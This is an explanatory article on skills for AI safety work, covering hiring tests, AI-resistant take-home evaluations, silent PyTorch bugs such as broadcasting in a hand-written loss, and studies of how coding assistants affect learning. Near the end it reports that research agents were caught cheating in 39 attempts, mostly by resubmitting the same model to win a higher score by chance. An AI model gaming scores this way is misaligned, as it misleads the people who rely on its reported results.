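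MATS Research describes the study as a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study. The study doesn't report how many interviewees held each view, and nobody compared what managers said with whom they hired. MATS also runs a fellowship and was raising money for it, so it has an interest in finding that fellowships matter. It had not formally checked how well its 2024 report had held up. The finding about recommendations is still plausible, since managers had no obvious reason to play down their own interviews. For a learner, this finding means that employers can't easily see skill acquired entirely in private.

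### The usual tests

Employers combine several kinds of test. METR's *Careers* lists a coding screen, take-home tasks, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person work trial that typically lasts about two days. Not every applicant goes through all of them. AISI uses one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, followed by two to four interviews.

A **timed coding test** asks applicants to solve short programming problems within a time limit, often on a commercial platform such as CodeSignal. It is cheap to run and measures fluency. Yams and colleagues suggested that if two people have the same CodeSignal score, the faster one is the stronger Iterator. A few of their interviewees believed these scores would also predict how well someone reasons about AI safety, but most put more trust in conversations with several experts over weeks.

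In 2022, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* recommended practising on LeetCode, a website of algorithm puzzles, to get into a bootcamp run by the research group Redwood Research. But Apollo rules out LeetCode-style interviews.

A **take-home task** is longer and more like the job. Apollo's takes 2 to 2.5 hours and is typically followed by three one-hour interviews on similar work. Apollo advises applicants to prepare by building evaluations of language-model agents in Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool. This is unusually helpful advice because the preparation is itself a small research project.

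In a **work trial**, the applicant joins the team for a short time. METR pays for its trials, subject to visa rules. Its general expression-of-interest form, first posted in 2023, describes an ideal trial of one to four weeks, while its careers page gives two days. Some organisations in the second MATS study suggested four-week trials as an alternative to three-month fellowship projects. The trials would let them assess four to five times as many people, but participants would produce less research.

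**Fellowships** look for people who already have most of the skills the work requires. MATS's research phase lasted ten weeks in 2024, and yams and colleagues considered it more reliable to admit people who were already "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch. Some mentors interviewed more than a tenth of their applicants and based their choices mainly on the interview.

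*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the evidence on hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, although 2,000 to 2,500 people should complete one in 2026. The 3% figure comes from the author's own research, unpublished at the time. The review adds that even the best selection methods correlate only moderately with later job performance, and that reviewers with thousands of applications can spend little time on each. Similar programmes also use different criteria. A rejection is therefore weak evidence about someone's ability, and applying to several programmes makes sense.

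### When the models could pass

All these tests lose value if an AI system can do them as well as the applicant. Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account of this problem. Hume designed the take-home test for Anthropic's performance engineers, who make code run faster on the chips that train and run its models. These are not alignment jobs, but the test measured the kind of engineering skill safety teams also look for.

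Applicants received a slow program for a simulated AI chip and had four hours to speed it up. The score was the number of clock cycles the program needed. Hume left deep learning out of the test because he thought people with good fundamentals could learn it on the job. Applicants could use AI tools, as they could at work. Over 1,000 people completed the test from early 2024 onwards, and Anthropic hired dozens of them.

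Hume believes the test predicted performance. He points to an early applicant who scored far above the rest and soon found a way around a bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study and would have had little other evidence of their ability. These are selected successes, and Anthropic never saw how rejected applicants would have performed.

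By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human solution from the four-hour test. Hume used the model to find where it began to struggle, made that the new starting point, and cut the time limit to two hours. The new version depended more on clever ideas and less on debugging and writing large amounts of code.

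The test remained usable for several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and then stopped, having concluded, as most people did, that the chip's memory speed made further progress impossible. When Hume told the model what cycle count was achievable, it found the trick it had missed, and after two hours it equalled the best score a human had achieved within the time limit. That person had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

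People still had an advantage when given more time. Opus 4.5's solution took 1,790 cycles after an ordinary session and 1,487 after 11.5 hours in a more elaborate set-up. Hume reported in January 2026 that the fastest human solution was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved. However, it is hard to require applicants to take a test that lasts many hours.

Some colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume refused, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people still mattered in the real job, where they work with AI. Others suggested requiring applicants to beat Claude by a wide margin. He objected that people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, by which time Claude is far ahead, so an applicant's best strategy might be to sit back and watch Claude work.

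He first tried a harder problem from his own work, which involved rearranging data in a chip's memory. Claude solved it when given more time to think, probably because many engineers had written about similar problems. He then chose puzzles in a tiny, strange programming language that resembles little in the model's training data. Opus 4.5 failed the one puzzle he tested it on.

The new test includes no debugging tools. Applicants can print intermediate values or have an AI model build a debugger in a few minutes, and the test partly measures which they choose. Early scores matched the quality of applicants' past work, though Hume gives no figures. He regrets that the puzzles no longer resemble the job.

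Hume says people on his team still debug hard problems, design systems, analyze performance, work out how to verify that systems are correct, and simplify Claude's code. He finds these skills difficult to test objectively in a short time, so Anthropic's test now measures the ability to reason about an unfamiliar problem instead.

Opus 4.5 solved the new take-home task at Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, almost at the first attempt, according to the company's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*. Elicit decided against setting tasks just beyond the reach of current models because it would have to rewrite them constantly. Some of its interviews now exclude AI, including simple coding problems that check basic fluency for certain roles. In the longer technical sessions, applicants use whatever agents they like, and interviewers judge how they set priorities, explain decisions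 and recognise risks.

One strong candidate spent the first ten minutes reading the specification and planning with an agent, decided which requirements to postpone, and found a gap that most others missed. The candidate did not finish every requirement but could explain each choice. Weak candidates let the agent write everything and approved it without reading it.

Elicit still considers it essential for applicants to understand the code. Its interviewers often see people skim a long change and say it is good when they cannot have reviewed it. The MATS interviewees found the same fault in junior engineers. Elicit was not yet testing code review directly but expected to start within a few months.

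## Framework fluency and conceptual understanding

The weak candidates in Elicit's interviews approved code they had not read. Reading code that trains a network helps only someone who can follow the framework and knows what the code is supposed to compute, and people can have either ability without the other.

**Framework fluency** is the ability to write, read and debug code in a deep-learning framework quickly and without constantly looking things up. **Conceptual understanding** is knowing what a method computes and why, well enough to predict its behaviour and notice when a result cannot be right.

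A programmer who is fluent in a framework can print the loss of a new, untrained network for sorting pictures into ten classes within seconds, but needs conceptual understanding to predict that the loss should be near 2.3. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 10%, and −ln 0.1 is 2.30.

Writing code depends mostly on fluency, because the programmer must know which functions exist and what inputs they take. Reading and debugging also require conceptual understanding. A fluent reader can see that a line subtracts one tensor from another, but needs understanding to say what the whole program measures. Similarly, a fluent programmer can display a program's values while debugging, but needs understanding to recognize which one is wrong. When Anthropic tested participants in a trial of AI assistance, it gave most weight to debugging, code reading and concepts, which it considered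 the most important for overseeing AI-written code.

### A loss that rewards guessing the mean

Suppose a network predicts one number for each of 64 examples. A PyTorch layer with one output returns a table of 64 rows and one column, or shape (64, 1). The targets often come as a plain list, with shape (64). The programmer writes the squared error by hand:

```python
loss = ((pred - target) ** 2).mean()
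```

When two tensors have different shapes, PyTorch uses broadcasting: it lines the shapes up from the last dimension and stretches any dimension that is missing or has size 1. Here, broadcasting turns both tensors into 64 × 64 tables, so the subtraction compares every prediction with every target and produces 4,096 differences instead of 64. The last step averages them into a single number, so training continues as usual.

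Call the predictions pᵢ, the targets tⱼ, their number n and the mean target t̄. The program computes

L = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢ − tⱼ)²

To see what minimises this, write pᵢ − tⱼ as (pᵢ − t̄) + (t̄ − tⱼ) and expand the square. The cross terms add up to zero, because the targets' deviations from their own mean cancel out. That leaves

L = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − t̄)² + (1/n) Σⱼ (tⱼ − t̄)²

The second part is the variance of the targets, which the network cannot change. The first part is smallest, at zero, when every prediction equals the mean target, so training pushes the network to ignore its input.

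A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *400% higher error with PyTorch compared with identical Keras model* gives an example of the problem in which the targets are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 0.9, 1.9 and 2.9. The correct loss is 0.01, but the broadcast version gives 1.34. Predicting 2 every time would lower the broadcast loss to 0.67, so training would push these nearly perfect predictions towards 2 for every input.

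The person who started the thread had built the same network in PyTorch and in Keras, another framework, to predict the sum of the sines of ten numbers. The Keras predictions had a correlation of 0.912 with the right answers, and the PyTorch predictions only 0.217. They had already worked through ten explanations from earlier threads, including numerical precision, random seeds and the optimiser. A lower learning rate raised the PyTorch correlation to 0.576 and different starting weights raised it to 0.639, so both looked like partial fixes.

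The program used batches of 32, so each target made up 1/32 of its batch's mean. That left a weak signal from the correct target, and the algebra suggests that a lower learning rate helped by averaging this signal over more batches. Giving the targets a second dimension with `unsqueeze(1)` fixed the bug itself.

The reply did not mention another limitation of the code. Neither version of the network has a non-linear function between its layers, so both can fit only linear relationships. With these inputs, the best linear prediction has a correlation of about 0.92 with a sum of sines, so the Keras network, which the user took as the standard, was already close to the best result it could achieve. The user was fluent enough to write the experiment in two frameworks, but spotting either problem required a closer look at what the code computed.

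PyTorch's built-in squared-error function prints a warning when the shapes differ, but the user's handwritten version bypassed it. The warning does not always help. In *Runtime warning loss.backward resize*, a user with batches of 64 could not see why PyTorch expected a shape of [64, 64]. The code ran and the network seemed to fit properly, so the user also asked how to make the program print fewer warnings. In *User warning incorrect target size. Sizes appear to be correct*, another user printed both shapes, believed they matched and wondered whether PyTorch had a bug. A beginner in the thread *Learning* had already found the right call and wanted to know why it "magically" worked.

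Upgrading PyTorch can introduce this bug into code that used to be correct. Earlier versions treated two tensors with the same number of elements as plain lists, so the handwritten loss above would have given the right answer. PyTorch's documentation now includes a warning that broadcasting can change the result of code written for those versions.

### Two other mismatches

Some people understand the concepts but lack fluency with the framework. For example, a researcher might be able to explain attention well and want to know what one part of it does in GPT-2 Small. Each layer runs 12 attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and each head produces 64 numbers per token. The layer joins these into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream.

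In Hugging Face's version of GPT-2, a hook on the attention module's output receives the numbers after the output projection. Suppose a researcher takes numbers 448 to 511 as the output of head 7, counting from 0. The program returns 64 numbers per token, as it should, but the projection has already mixed all 12 heads into each number, so any conclusion about head 7 will be about a mixture of heads.

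The hook belongs on the projection's input. The researcher could have learned this by reading the module's code or by running a check. Multiplying each head's 64 numbers by that head's part of the projection matrix, then adding the 12 results and the bias, should reproduce the module's output.

The opposite case is a person who can call a fine-tuning library but cannot interpret its output. Suppose they fine-tune GPT-2 Small on questions and answers, and the loss falls from 10.9 to 6.2 over a few hundred steps. The starting loss is a sign of a fault, although the curve looks healthy. A trained language model should start at around 3 on ordinary English text, whereas 10.9 is close to the loss of a network that gives all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability (ln 50,257, or 10.8). The weights have probably failed to load, or the text is being tokenized with another model's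 tokenizer.

A first loss of 0.02 would be just as suspicious, because it would mean the model already gave the right token a probability of about 98%. One possible cause is dividing the summed loss by the wrong number of tokens. If only one token in 150 counts towards the loss but the program divides by the total number of tokens, a loss of 3 shrinks to 0.02.

### How people find silent bugs

For *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs*, Hong, Sun and colleagues collected 14,523 posts from the official PyTorch forum and narrowed them to 365 solved cases of silent bugs. About 80% of these produced abnormal outputs, such as a loss that would not fall or a network that always predicted the same class. Others only made the program slow. Developers with more than a year's experience also asked about simple cases.

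The symptoms often did not reveal the cause. Hong and colleagues give the example of a programmer who forgets to reset the gradients and responds to the bad results by improving the data. The results may get better, and the programmer then concludes that the data was at fault.

These figures probably overstate how easy silent bugs are to notice, because every case in the sample came from someone who had noticed a problem. Someone whose bug lowers accuracy from 91% to 88% may never notice it, and so never post about it on a forum.

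The fault may also be in the framework itself. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) describes 77 reproducible silent bugs in TensorFlow, so correct user code could still compute the wrong result.

Automatic checks can catch some silent bugs. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a library that runs 18 checks on a model and a single batch of data. One check replaces the first example in the batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the outputs for the other examples stay the same. In GCViT, an image model from the widely used timm library, this exposed a bug that made the predictions for one picture depend on the others in the batch. Another check trains on the same batch repeatedly until the loss reaches a target, by default 10% of its initial value, and fails if the loss does not decrease. The shape mismatch may not trigger that failure, because its loss does decrease,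 towards the variance of the targets.

Gwardys planted bugs in 191 models that had not been used to tune the library, and the checks caught 78% of the bugs. But a tool of this kind could detect only 3 of 28 real bugs that other researchers had reproduced from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and only 3 of 18 in a second collection. The planted bugs were of types the checks could in principle detect, so the 78% figure is a poor guide to how many mistakes a researcher will find this way.

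Large training runs need checks at every stage. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Amazon uses for these checks. They point out that a falling loss shows only that the model is fitting the tokens it receives, even if those are the wrong tokens. They found 61 problems across five language models and three training frameworks, and 32 of these were silent.

Many of the system's checks rely on knowing the right answer in advance. Before loading a model, the system fills every parameter with "not a number", so any parameter the loader skips is easy to spot. It also trains for one step at a learning rate of zero and checks that the exported weights equal the originals. Neither check needs advanced mathematics, but devising them required a good understanding of the procedure.

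In the system Wen and colleagues describe, a coding agent chooses the settings to test, runs the checks and proposes causes, but it cannot change the rules for passing. A human reviewer approves its plan, decides on critical changes and confirms each problem. This is one company's account of its own system, and it does not cover what the agent would miss without the reviewer. Still, the people involved write little of the code and mainly need to judge evidence.

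### Do writing, reading and explaining develop together?

Learners could ignore the distinction if practice in writing code reliably taught the other skills too. The closest evidence comes from introductory programming courses, where researchers have compared students' ability to write code, explain it and trace it (work out by hand what it will do). The students wrote short programs without neural networks, so the results apply only loosely to deep learning.

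Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008), in *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, analysed the exams of 38 students. Writing scores correlated with scores for tracing loops (0.63) and for explaining code in plain English (0.56). Together, the two skills accounted for 46% of the variation in writing scores. Some of the remaining variation was presumably due to the inaccuracy of a short exam. Lopez and colleagues suggested that the skills may form a hierarchy, with tracing and explaining below writing.

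This order did not hold up well in a much larger study. *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2022) compared 151 possible arrangements of the skills, using four exams taken by more than 600 students. The original hierarchy ranked between 9th and 125th, depending on the exam. The skills were so closely correlated that exam scores could not show which came first. Fowler and colleagues concluded that researchers would have to teach the skills in different orders and compare the results.

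Pradhan Newar, Fowler and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Hierarchies with Conviction*, tried to get more out of exam data with a measure that has a direction. If B is a prerequisite of A, few students should manage A without B. The measure, called conviction, is

P(A) × P(not B) / P(A and not B)

In their example, 50 of 100 students succeed at A and 65 at B, and only 5 succeed at A but not B. The conviction from A to B is 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.05 = 3.5, and from B to A it is 1.6, so B looks like the prerequisite.

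On the real exams, tracing looked like a prerequisite for writing. Writing looked like a prerequisite for explaining when the cut-off for success was the mean score, but there was no clear relationship when it was the median. The tracing questions were easier on most topics, and an easy question can look like a prerequisite because most people get it right.

The skills tend to go together, and nobody has established the best order for learning them. The students in these studies had to write code themselves to pass, so someone who has an agent write everything may not develop the other skills at the same rate.

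### Theory first or practice first

Some people in AI safety advise researchers to learn general theories of deep learning instead of recreating GPT or studying PyTorch. Their argument needs three premises:

1. Safety researchers want to understand neural networks in general, including future ones.
2. A general theory covers many networks, while engineering practice mostly teaches one architecture and one tool.
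3. Time is short, so researchers should study what applies most widely.

Newcomers to the field tend to learn the same two theories, one about circuits (small parts of a network that do a recognisable job) and one about the mathematics of transformers, because a well-known course refers to both. The field would have a wider range of ideas if different people learned different theories.

The second premise is the weak one. A theory that covers many networks is useful only if it also predicts something researchers need to know about them. Competing theories draw on splines, thermodynamics, statistical mechanics and even quantum physics, and their number suggests that none has yet proved useful. Someone could master one and still take the output of the wrong attention head. The argument about variety is stronger, since a field can spare a few people to work on unproven theories, but it is a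 poor guide for a beginner who needs to complete a first experiment.

Nanda and Smith recommend the opposite order. They think people wildly overestimate the core skills needed, and should learn a few essentials, start on the research, and pick up the rest as it comes up. For coding in particular, they say people learn more from the unexpected problems in getting something to work than from trying to grasp the concepts first. This approach suits interpretability because the field advances by experiment. Readers also get more from a paper about attention heads if they have printed the output of one.

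Practice teaches through feedback, but a silent bug gives none. The forum user whose network "seems to fit properly" could have repeated the exercise twenty times without learning anything about broadcasting. Nanda and Smith partly solve this with an exercise that includes tests. In research, however, learners have to write their own tests, and writing good ones takes the understanding that the practice was meant to produce. A coding agent can reduce feedback further by solving unexpected problems before the learner sees them.

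The three worked cases suggest a compromise, because knowing one specific fact would have prevented each mistake, without a general theory of deep learning: the mean minimises a sum of squares, the output projection mixes the heads, and uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 50,257. A learner can study one method at a time, write down the shapes and the first loss they expect, and then run the code. If a prediction is wrong, they can notice a mistake that would otherwise produce no error message. No experiment has compared this with the other two approaches.

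### How much mathematics, and for what

Nanda and Smith consider the essential mathematics for interpretability to be linear algebra, basic probability and enough calculus to understand gradients and the chain rule. Most of this appears in a first university course.

Linear algebra comes first because researchers treat activations as directions in space. Nanda and Smith want learners to understand a change of basis, which means describing the same vector with different coordinates. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and a linear probe has the weights (0.6, 0.8). The probe's output is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. If the coordinates are rotated so that the activation becomes (5, 0), the probe's weights become (1, 0) and the output is still 5. A researcher who knows that individual coordinates depend on the choice of basis will hesitate to give a meaning to coordinate 300 of the residual stream merely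 because it is often large.

Researchers need calculus mainly to see how the loss affects each parameter. With the shape mismatch, the gradient for each prediction is 2(pᵢ − t̄)/n instead of 2(pᵢ − tᵢ)/n. The error is visible in the first formula, which includes the example's own target only through the mean.

Probability helps a learner understand the loss of a language model, which is a negative log likelihood, and the error bars in evaluations. Nanda and Smith list singular value decomposition and eigenvectors as useful extras. A learner can postpone these topics until they would help answer a question, such as how many directions a weight matrix effectively uses.

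### The mix for each kind of work

Interpretability research requires the most framework fluency and the most conceptual understanding. The researcher has to know the parts of the transformer and where the code stores each part's output. Writing code quickly matters least, because an agent can write a hook to capture that output, but the researcher has to check which tensor the hook returns.

People who train models need to understand the loss, the data and the optimiser more than they need to know the framework by heart. They still need enough fluency to inspect a run, for example to print the tokens a loss mask covers when they suspect the mask is wrong. Infrastructure work requires more fluency, including with code that other people wrote.

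Evaluations can also have silent bugs. If two models' results come back in different orders, a question-by-question comparison pairs answers to different questions. Both models' total scores are still correct, so nothing looks odd, but the error bar on the difference is wrong. To prevent this, the researcher needs ordinary Python skills and a clear understanding of the assumptions behind the statistics.

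Theorists who want to test a prediction on a trained network can have an AI agent write the experiment or work with someone who knows the framework, as long as they first state which result would count against the theory.

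## What AI coding assistants change

A theorist who has an agent write an experiment may get a result without understanding the code. A score earned with an assistant's help doesn't show whether someone could do the task alone or notice a mistake in the assistant's work.

Ordinary course records cannot separate these abilities. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reanalysed the chatbot conversations and grades of 181 university students. The students scored substantially higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they could not. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so this comparison cannot establish that AI caused the gap. Establishing that would require an experiment that gives an assistant to randomly chosen people and then tests everyone without it.

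### An experiment with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran such an experiment with 52 developers, most of them professionals or freelancers. All had used Python for more than a year and had tried AI coding help, but none had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a server.

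Shen and Tamkin put 26 people in each of two groups. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. One group also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the second was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Participants knew a quiz would follow but were told to work as fast as possible.

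The quiz had 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, on debugging, reading code and concepts. Nobody was allowed to use AI for it. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because syntax errors are easy to fix with a web search or an AI query.

According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The company and the paper both describe the difference as "17%", meaning percentage points; the relative drop is 25%. Even 17 percentage points seems slightly too high, because the paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15.4 percentage points, and a chart in Anthropic's summary shows the unassisted group at about 65%.

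The two averages were about three-quarters of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 0.738). If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the unassisted group would outscore a random person from the assisted group about 70% of the time. The p-value was 0.010, meaning that if the assistant had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 1% of such experiments. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since the 95% interval calculated from these figures is roughly 4 to 27 percentage points.

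The assistant saved little time. People who had it took about 23 minutes on average and those without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap in quiz scores was largest for debugging. The median participant met three errors without the assistant and one with it. Some of these errors involved Trio's main ideas. For example, Python warns when a program calls an asynchronous function but never waits for its result, and fixing this requires some understanding of how Trio runs functions. Shen and Tamkin think people learned from solving such errors themselves. This is plausible, but they did not vary the number of errors independently of access to the assistant.

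### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with the assistant into six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the assistant write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
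| Conceptual questions | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Asked a few questions, then delegated all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Had the assistant find and fix problems or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the unassisted group's score, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio, so this gap doesn't show that the assistant only harmed people who let it do their thinking. The 86% comes from two people. Anthropic does not claim that the patterns caused the scores.

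People who retyped the assistant's code took longer than those who pasted it but did no better on the quiz, which counts against the common advice to type out code instead of pasting it.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz immediately afterward, so it could not measure what they remembered a month later. They were paid a flat fee and told to hurry, so they also had less reason to learn than they would in a job. The assistant they used, GPT-4o in a chat window, is much less capable than a current coding agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because users do not have to think about what to ask.

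Nobody has repeated the experiment with PyTorch, where the result might differ. Many mistakes in Trio produce an error message that a learner can work through, but silent bugs such as the shape mismatch don't, so learners miss that lesson whether or not they use AI.

### Later experiments, and a contrary result

In the closest follow-up, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

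The students then answered 12 questions about their own programs without looking at the full code. They had to say, for instance, which functions the program contained, or what would happen if a certain line changed. The agent users had finished faster and produced more accurate pages, but they scored much lower on the questions (d above 0.80, p below 0.002).

In a final task, everyone had to add features to their own page using only the limited chatbot. The agent users did slightly better, but they had started with more complete pages, and when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that, the agent users did worse. Most students still preferred the agent.

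This experiment measured whether people understood a program they had just made, while Shen and Tamkin measured whether they had learned a library. The comparison group also had some AI help. But the two results are consistent, and *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) fits with them. It compared 29 students who used AI with 26 who did not. The AI users averaged 89% on the coding assessment, compared with 69% for the others, but did worse on a retention quiz both right after the session and later. At the later quiz, 41% of the AI users could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others.

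The main contrary evidence comes from longer courses. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming education with 1,069 participants. When students could use AI in the final exam, those who had learned with it scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who had learned without it. When the exam excluded AI, the difference was −0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.24.

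On average, then, learning with AI neither helped nor clearly harmed how well students did without it. That average rules out a typical loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found, though the studies varied widely. The students in these studies had weeks of teaching and knew that an exam was coming, which may have protected them. Six of the ten studies were not full experiments. All ten date from 2023 to 2025, so they provide little evidence about coding agents.

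The design of the assistant may matter too. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 people to an unrestricted chatbot, a tutor that withheld complete solutions, or the same kind of tutor with a workbench for writing and running code. The group with the workbench learned the most. However, the tutor's developers ran the study, and it can't show that such a tutor is better than no AI because every group used AI.

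Over several years, the effect may depend on whether people use AI alongside practice or instead of it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and checked which of them reached two supervised contests that ban AI. Both kinds of user can submit the same code on the open website, but the patterns fit the idea that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who add AI to their practice and exclude those who replace practice with it. Yao did not assign these habits at random, so other differences between the users could explain part of the patterns.

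### Learning with a language model

Neel Nanda's advice seems to contradict these findings. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that anyone entering a field without using language models was making a mistake. He thinks they are poor substitutes for experts but about as good as a junior colleague, which is enough to help a novice. He also wants learners to make them a core part of how they write code.

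His techniques, however, leave much of the thinking to the learner. He advises against simply asking for a summary of a paper, because people find it hard to tell whether they have understood what they read. Instead, he suggests giving the model the whole paper, asking it for exercises and questions, answering them, and having it point out what the answers missed. The learner can also summarise the paper in their own words and ask for corrections. For coding questions, he recommends giving the model the library's source code so that it does not have to rely on its training data.

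When he pretends that someone else wrote an explanation, he changes the story to adjust how harshly the model criticizes it. Telling the model that a friend wants brutal honesty produces milder criticism than saying that the author is a moron. If an answer matters, he asks several models the same question, then has one of them assess and combine the replies.

For example, someone learning activation patching could explain to an AI assistant why restoring one part of a network sometimes has no effect, then ask for a new example and predict the result before reading the answer. This is close to what people in the top three rows of the table did with Trio. Students can learn to work this way. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) found in a randomised trial that brief teaching improved learning-oriented prompting in an introductory programming course.

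Nanda's view therefore matches the experimental results on explanations but conflicts with them, at least on the surface, on code. This is partly because they observed different things. Nanda saw junior researchers produce better research with better models but did not test what they could do without them, whereas Shen and Tamkin took the assistant away before the quiz. Both observations can be true, because a researcher can become more productive while learning less about each tool they use.

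A learner can handle this by deciding what each exercise is meant to teach. If the happiness-steering exercise is meant to teach hooks, they should write and debug the hook themselves, but can let the assistant write the plotting code and the requests to the model that rates the texts. When the hook fails, they can write down what they think is wrong before asking for help, since the people who repeatedly handed their problems to the assistant had the lowest scores. If the assistant supplies a fix, they can ask why the old line failed and use the explanation to predict the shape of the next tensor. Nobody has tested this routine on deep-learning code, but it takes only a few minutes per error.

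### What agents can do alone

How much of this practice is worth the time depends on what agents still need people for. In most tests of AI research ability, an agent tries to improve a fixed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions with no such score. They took the central question of an unpublished paper, had an agent write its own paper on that question, and asked the original authors to review the agent's paper.

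They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other looked for a way to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, web access, GPU time and a separate $3,000 for model usage.

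The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a fault in the software around the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered the question predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

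The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The persona agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but it ran a quick test of the first, saw some positive results, and settled on it after five hours. The agent working on tables tried six approaches in fourteen hours, mostly with artificial changes to the data. When they failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

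AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems while the agents were still working. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a better design. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues say the agents failed because they showed poor judgement, responded uncreatively to problems, didn't abandon dead ends, used time and money poorly, and tended to forget instructions.

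Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A repeat of the table study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, although that agent found suitable real-world data. The team plans to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the finding may soon be out of date.

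The same model did far better when people had already turned the question into a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small language models to avoid ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, wrote the code, and trained a model for about 30 minutes per attempt.

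Each method's score depended on how much of the gap to perfect performance it closed on three to five benchmarks. For example, if a model answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half of the gap. The program combined these fractions using the geometric mean, which multiplies them, so a method that closed half of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 0.33.

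For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the AI methods with ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the best AI method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

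The comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents learned from every result. The AI score was also the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it. If each measurement had a standard error of 3 points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods would score about 8 points above its true performance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

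In a second, fairer comparison, 30 new runs started from a human idea, and in 30 others the AI chose its own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference, so experienced researchers' suggestions for methods seem to have added little on these tasks.

People still decided which behaviours counted as failures, chose and validated the benchmarks, kept one benchmark hidden, and wrote the rules. These choices affected the outcome, because methods that agents optimised on only one benchmark did not generalise. The rules also mattered, because a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

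### Is learning to code now wasted effort?

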